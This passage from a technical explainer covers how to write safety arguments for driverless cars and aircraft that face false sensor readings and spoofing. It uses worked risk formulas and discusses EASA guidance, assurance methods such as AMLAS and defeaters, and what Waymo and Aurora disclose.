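Under the concept paper, developers should identify security threats specific to machine learning and test how the model behaves in adverse conditions, including with inputs designed to mislead it. But the paper sets no general limit on how many good outputs a monitor may reject. The monitors in the runway-detection experiment described earlier would in principle meet the paper's request for monitoring, although they rejected 41% of the images.

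EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI, and accepted comments until February 2026. The proposal is also meant to align aviation with the EU's AI Act. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation, so the first would not cover everything an aircraft manufacturer must show.

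A joint standard, EUROCAE ED-324/SAE ARP6983, is supposed to provide the detailed engineering method, but it was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. The first edition is limited to models that are trained beforehand on labelled examples and do not keep learning in service. Developers would define the component's operational design domain, manage the data that represent that domain, and verify that the installed model behaves like the one they trained. They could also use conventional software to check the model's inputs and outputs.

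The draft mostly leaves the handling of rejected outputs to the design of the wider system, which ARP4754B covers. If a camera network for landing hands over to satellite guidance when its confidence is low, the safety assessment has to consider fog and spoofing on the same approach. Fog and spoofing are independent in most places, but at an airport near a conflict zone, where spoofing is constant, the chance of both is the chance of fog.

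## Writing the safety argument for false readings

Whichever rules apply, engineers eventually have to write down why false readings will not hurt people. Consider a driverless car that travels through a city at up to 50 km/h and detects obstacles with lidar and cameras. Its safety case might contain this claim:

*Within its operational design domain, the car is acceptably safe even when it detects an obstacle that isn't there or misses one that is.*

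The safety case has to define "acceptably safe". In this example, it means that these errors cause no more than 2 injury accidents per million hours of driving. The limit is invented, like the other rates and probabilities in the worked examples below.

### Four claims, their evidence and their doubts

Each reading is either true or false, and the car's monitor either accepts or rejects it. True readings that the monitor accepts belong to ordinary driving, which another part of the safety case covers. The other three combinations lead to four claims.

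| Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects false readings in time | Staged attacks on moving cars, recordings of natural reflections, an analysis of what the sensors share | The tests include only attacks that someone has thought of |
| The fallback is safe | Trials of stopping and of driving slowly without the rejected sensor | The fallback may use the same false data |
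| Undetected false readings are tolerable | Simulations and track tests with the monitor switched off | An attacker can choose the worst place and moment |
| False alarms are tolerable | Alarm counts from ordinary driving | Alarms may cluster, or someone may trigger them deliberately |

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 90% of false readings, testers need 29 independent tests without a miss. Repeating one attack 29 times is little better than testing it once, because a monitor that catches an attack once will probably catch it again. The testers need a variety of attacks, but they cannot randomly sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

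Testing alone is impractical for the fallback, because it would take about 3,000 fallbacks without an injury to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 injures someone. A developer would have to combine fewer trials with an analysis of stopping distances, following traffic and the data that the fallback uses.

The claim about false alarms is the easiest to support, because every hour of normal driving provides evidence.

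### Adding up the risk

The four claims fit into one formula:

hazard rate = *a* × [(1 − *d*) × *u* + *d* × *f*] + *r* × *f*

Here *a* is the rate of false readings, *r* is the rate of false alarms, and *d* is the probability that the monitor detects a false reading in time. The chance of an injury accident is *u* if the monitor misses the false reading or detects it too late, and *f* during the fallback.

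A ghost obstacle usually causes needless braking, whereas a missing obstacle can cause a collision, so the two need separate values.

| Per million hours of driving | Ghost obstacle | Missing obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| False readings (*a*) | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of detection (*d*) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of injury if undetected (*u*) | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of injury in fallback (*f*) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
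| Accidents from undetected readings | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Accidents during fallback | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The accidents in the table add up to 0.7. If the monitor also raises 1,000 false alarms per million hours, these cause 1 more accident. The total is then 1.7, which is within the car's limit of 2.

False alarms cause 59% of these accidents, although each false alarm is far less dangerous than a missed pedestrian. They cause most of the accidents whenever *r* × *f* exceeds the rest of the formula, which in this example happens above about 700 false alarms per million hours.

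Without the monitor, there would be 6 accidents per million hours. A monitor reduces the risk only if

*r* × *f* < *a* × *d* × (*u* − *f*)

The right-hand side is 4.5 for missing obstacles but 0.8 for ghosts. A monitor that caught only ghosts and raised the same number of false alarms would therefore cause more accidents than it prevented.

Making the monitor more sensitive can also increase accidents. If detection improves to 99% but false alarms triple, the total rises to 3.2 accidents. Making the fallback ten times safer instead cuts the total to 0.7.

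The formula uses the same *f* for true and false alarms. A full analysis needs a separate value for each, because the fallback is probably more dangerous during a real attack, when the rejected sensor is unusable and others may be affected too.

### What changes for an aircraft with a false position

The same four claims apply to an aircraft with a false satellite position, but the time scale is longer. If the false position drifts sideways at 2 metres per second, it takes about 15 minutes to reach a tolerance of one nautical mile. In that time, the crew or a controller may notice the error, or a comparison with ground beacons may reveal it. The argument has to cover every function that uses the position, because a crew who notice a wrong map may still get false terrain warnings.

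The fallback has to last until landing. It depends on enough fuel, working beacons and controllers with time to help. The argument needs a fifth claim, that receivers and stored data recover after the interference, because some aircraft have kept false data for hours.

Suppose that every flight on a two-hour route encounters spoofing once, so *a* is 0.5 per hour, and that on a quiet route *a* is one per million hours. On both routes, *d* is 99%, *u* is 1 in 10,000, *f* is 1 in 100,000 and *r* is one per 1,000 hours. The table shows the expected number of hazardous events. The limit for a hazardous failure is 1.

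| Per 10 million flight hours | Constantly spoofed route | Quiet route |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected false positions | 5 | 0.00001 |
| Fallback after detection | 50 | 0.0001 |
| False alarms | 0.1 | 0.1 |

False alarms cause nearly all the risk on the quiet route, while the fallback causes nearly all of it on the spoofed route. Even perfect detection would leave the spoofed route's total risk 50 times over the limit, so the airline would need a better fallback or a different route.

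*a* is easier to estimate in aviation. Most spoofing of airliners is a side effect of armed conflicts, so analysts can estimate *a* for each route by counting affected flights. The estimate can go out of date quickly, as it did in the Gulf in March 2026.

### Why nobody can estimate the rate of deliberate attacks

A carmaker can estimate how often reflections and hardware faults occur by counting them and dividing by the hours driven. The same method works for attacks only if future driving resembles past driving, and an attacker can change that by deciding to act. If a fleet drives 3 million hours without an attack, the estimated rate is below one per million hours with 95% confidence, but one person with a working method could then attack dozens of cars at the same junction in a day.

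The fleet's record may also be incomplete, because a successful attack that triggers no alarm can look like an ordinary driving error. Attackers respond to defences, so improving *d* for one attack can raise *a* for another. For example, if the monitor detects ghosts well, attackers may start hiding obstacles instead.

This uncertainty matters because the rate of false readings determines whether the monitor is worth having. In the example, if false readings were less than about a fifth as common, the monitor's false alarms would outweigh its benefit.

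### Arguing without an attack rate

**Attack-feasibility ratings** reflect factors such as the time, skill and equipment an attack would need. They help a team decide what to work on first, but a rating such as "low" isn't a number, so it can't be used in the formula. A rating can also go out of date, because an attack becomes easier once someone publishes instructions.

A rating can also look more informative than it is. Rahim, Ali and Barabady (2025), in *Navigating Security and Safety Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, rate 18 risks by likelihood and impact. The priority of each risk follows from its impact alone, so the likelihood ratings make no difference. They also rate some attacks as unlikely because the evidence for them is of lower quality, although lower-quality evidence only makes the likelihood more uncertain. They list GPS spoofing as a critical threat but leave it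 out of the 18.

**Claims conditional on a stated attacker** leave out *a*. For example, a developer might assume that the attacker has bought the same car and practised on it, but cannot change its software. The developer might then claim that each attempt by this attacker to hide an obstacle has about a 5% chance of injuring someone, which testers can try to disprove. However, the developer chooses which attacker to assume, and may choose one the car can handle. A low figure per attempt can also mislead, because 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of causing at least one injury.

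**Worst-case bounds**, suggested earlier, are limits on how much false or missing data the car can tolerate at each speed. Suppose its lidar normally detects a pedestrian 60 metres away. With a stopping distance of 23 metres at 50 km/h, the car can miss the pedestrian for the first 37 metres, or 2.7 seconds, and still stop in time. At 30 km/h, it can miss the pedestrian for 6 seconds. But if an attacker can hide someone indefinitely from every sensor, the only safe speed is zero. The developer therefore has to limit the worst case, which again requires an assumption about the attacker.

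**Sensitivity analysis** repeats the calculation with different values. The table shows injury accidents per million hours, and the last column shows the rate if the fallback were ten times safer.

| Rate of false readings | No monitor | Monitor | Monitor and safer fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the first estimate | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| First estimate | 6 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 times the first estimate | 60 | 8 | 6.2 |
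| 100 times the first estimate | 600 | 71 | 61 |

The monitor with the safer fallback is the best choice in every row, so the developer can choose it without knowing the attack rate. However, this method does not show which row is true. The design is within the limit of 2 in the first two rows and far outside it in the others.

The argument seems soundest when it rests on a conditional claim and a worst-case bound, because testers can check both. Sensitivity analysis can then guide design choices, and feasibility ratings can guide the order of work. Someone still has to decide whether the stated attacker is strong enough, and the safety case should name that person and give their reasons.

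### Bringing security into the safety case

A security-informed safety case treats attacks as possible causes of the hazards that safety engineers already analyse. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for people who review vehicle trials, describes an operational safety case, a system safety case and a security case. This division can work if the claim about ghost obstacles draws on all three.

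PAS 11281, a code of practice that the British standards body BSI published in 2018, gives recommendations on managing security risks that could affect road safety. It covers company culture, development, maintenance of defences, incidents and design. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, applied it to a modified Yamaha golf cart in a research project called TIGARS. They describe a risk assessment with seven steps:

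1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the purpose of the assessment.
2. Decide which threats matter and collect existing analyses.
3. Resolve conflicts between safety requirements and security policies. For example, a security policy might cut off a suspect sensor at once, when the car needs it to finish crossing a junction.
4. Trace hazards, causes and existing protection through the system's architecture.
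5. Turn the results into specific attack scenarios.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability they require and the harm they could do.
7. Review the defences and the assumptions about attackers, then add protection where necessary.

The fourth step is the hazard review mentioned earlier, in which safety and security specialists asked how each data flow in the cart could go wrong. For a missing camera image, they listed hardware failure and lens tampering as causes, and a cross-check with lidar as one of the mitigations.

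The team's own tests raised doubts about how well the lidar could support the camera. In indoor tests with the cart on rollers, the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance poorly. The software sometimes judged a stationary object to be too close when it was at a safe distance, and a single braking instruction was enough to force a complete stop. The software also often labelled a picture of a car, printed on a white panel, as a "bed".

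The small room and altered distance settings caused some of these problems, so the results do not show how the cart would perform outdoors. But the low detection rate, the forced stops and the lidar's blind-spot failures did not appear in the team's virtual simulation. A safety case that relied on that simulation to show that missed obstacles are tolerable would have omitted these problems.

In *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*, Šurković, Hanić and colleagues start with known hazards at an automated quarry and look for attacks that could cause them. Their worked argument ends with protections such as hardware isolation and authentication of messages inside the vehicle. These are sensible defences against someone who floods the vehicle's network with data, but they would not stop a forged lidar return, because the genuine sensor would send it in a correctly authenticated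 message.

Bloomfield and colleagues expect carmakers to find PAS 11281 challenging, partly because many decisions depend on expert judgement and too few people have the training.

### The argument for a learned component

The claim that the car detects false readings depends on the car's neural networks, so it needs a supporting argument about how developers built and tested them. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published a widely used method for making this argument, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. At each stage, developers collect evidence and use it to complete a template argument.

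Hodge and colleagues, also at York, describe a similar process. The system's hazards determine the safety requirements for the network. Developers must show that their data are complete, robust, accurate and balanced. They must also keep the verification data away from the people training the model. Independent testers check the result. If the network fails, the developers collect more data or change the requirements.

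Such a process depends on the initial hazard analysis. If the analysis does not list a hidden pedestrian as a possible effect of an attack, no requirement will cover it, and the later stages can produce an argument that looks complete but omits it. Some requirements also have to apply outside the network. If an attack removes all of a pedestrian's points from the lidar scan, better training will not help a network that uses only lidar, so the requirement has to apply to the camera, the monitor or the car's speed limit.

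### Recording doubts

A safety case tends to accumulate favourable evidence because the people who write it want approval. To counter this, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) that developers search for reasons why a claim might be wrong, called defeaters, and record in the safety case how they dealt with each one. They consider existing safety cases adequate for traditional systems but "floundering" with machine learning and security.

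*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for the claim. For the claim that the car detects false readings in time, the record might include these entries.

| Doubt | Type | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| In a track test, the monitor missed a hidden pedestrian | Rebutting | Correct the monitor and repeat the test |
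| The tests used forged pulses, but a mirror reflects the car's own coded light | Undercutting | Test mirrors separately |
| Someone may invent an attack that passes every check | Undercutting | Accept the doubt, give reasons and watch for new attacks |

One proposed measure of confidence counts how many of the identified doubts the developers have resolved. If they resolve two of three, the score is 2\|3. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. The score can also favor a team that identifies fewer doubts. A team that thought of two doubts and resolved both would score better than one that resolved 18 out of 20.

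Bloomfield and Rushby assess the case in favour, the doubts, and any doubts that remain separately, rather than reducing confidence to a single number. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses their categories for the doubts that remain. A future attacker would be a "contextual" doubt, one about outside conditions the developer does not control. The paper suggests monitoring the safety case during operation as one way to manage these doubts. It also classes a claim as unsupported if an investigation upholds a doubt about it, which prevents an average from hiding a known problem.

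This approach makes a weak assumption harder to hide, but how well it works depends on who looks for the doubts. A developer's own staff may miss what an outside attacker would see, so the search should include people who did not work on the design.

### What Waymo and Aurora disclose

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, explain how Waymo builds its safety case. They acknowledge the concern that safety cases attract only favourable evidence, and hope that publishing the method will help counter it. But they call their work "a methods paper, not a results paper", and state that it does not set out the safety case itself, so an outsider cannot use it to check how well Waymo's cars would handle a false reading.

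In an earlier safety report, Waymo (2020) said that its cars compare sensor data with detailed maps to find their position "rather than rely on GPS". This should make them less vulnerable to false satellite positions. But it also makes them more dependent on matching sensor data to maps, and false lidar points can disrupt that kind of matching.

Aurora, which operates automated trucks in Texas, has published the top four levels of its safety case framework. The framework divides the main claim into five: the vehicle is safe in normal operation, it is safe when something fails, it is continuously improving, it is safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora says the full framework contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence.

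Aurora's interview with its security chief (2025) lists sensors among the possible targets of an attack. The truck pulls over if its security software detects a threat that needs a response. Aurora also verifies that hardware and software are authentic, but a genuine lidar that receives false light would pass that check.

Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a long-range lidar "designed to respond to only the signals it creates". Aurora says this design reduces interference from the sun and other lidars, but does not support the claim with results from deliberate attacks. The claim also does not cover the conventional pulsed lidar that the trucks carry for shorter distances.

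Companies have good reason to withhold some details, since an exact list of what a monitor misses would help attackers. They could still show the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates to an independent reviewer and publish the reviewer's conclusions.

### Reopening the argument

A safety argument about attacks goes out of date faster than one about equipment faults. Šurković and colleagues therefore expect developers to revisit it more often, and warn that a fixed argument might need rebuilding after every update. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis periodically and whenever a safety-related component changes or new threat information appears. Aurora says it revalidates its threat models as part of each software release.

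Fleet data can show that an assumption has failed. Aurora monitors how often its trucks brake hard and investigates if the rate rises. If a fleet normally brakes hard 20 times a month, chance alone would produce 35 or more hard-braking events about once every 670 months. A company that applied this threshold to such fleets in 50 cities would get about one false alarm a year, a manageable number. This measure suits ghost obstacles but can miss failures to detect real ones, because a truck does not brake for an obstacle it has not detected.

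Moving the fleet to a new city can also invalidate an estimate, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a detector misses 2% of obstacles in clear weather and 20% in fog. Its average miss rate is 2.2% where fog makes up 1% of driving, but 3.8% where fog makes up 10%. Herd and colleagues estimate rates separately for each situation, so developers can recalculate the average. When the vehicle is unsure of the situation, their method divides the evidence between the possible ones. If the vehicle is 80% sure that it was in fog, 0.8 of a failure counts towards fog and the rest towards other conditions.

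A newly published attack is a reason to reopen the safety argument, even if nobody has used it on the road. Suppose researchers publish a method of hiding obstacles, and the example car's monitor detects it only 40% of the time instead of 90%. If all attempts to hide obstacles used that method, the total would rise from 1.7 to 4.2 injury accidents per million hours, more than twice the limit.

The developer could lower the car's speed while engineers work on a correction. If this reduced the chance that an undetected missing obstacle would cause an injury from 50% to 10%, the total would fall to 1.8, just within the limit. But if publication also doubled the number of attempts, the total would be 2.4. The developer cannot know whether attempts will double, so it might suspend the service in places where a hidden obstacle would be most dangerous.

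When developers correct the monitor, they lose some of the old evidence, because false-alarm counts for the previous version may not apply to the new one. They can recover part of it by running the new monitor on recorded drives or in "shadow mode", where it processes live data without controlling the car. They would also need to repeat the earlier attack tests, since a change that catches the new attack may let an old one through.
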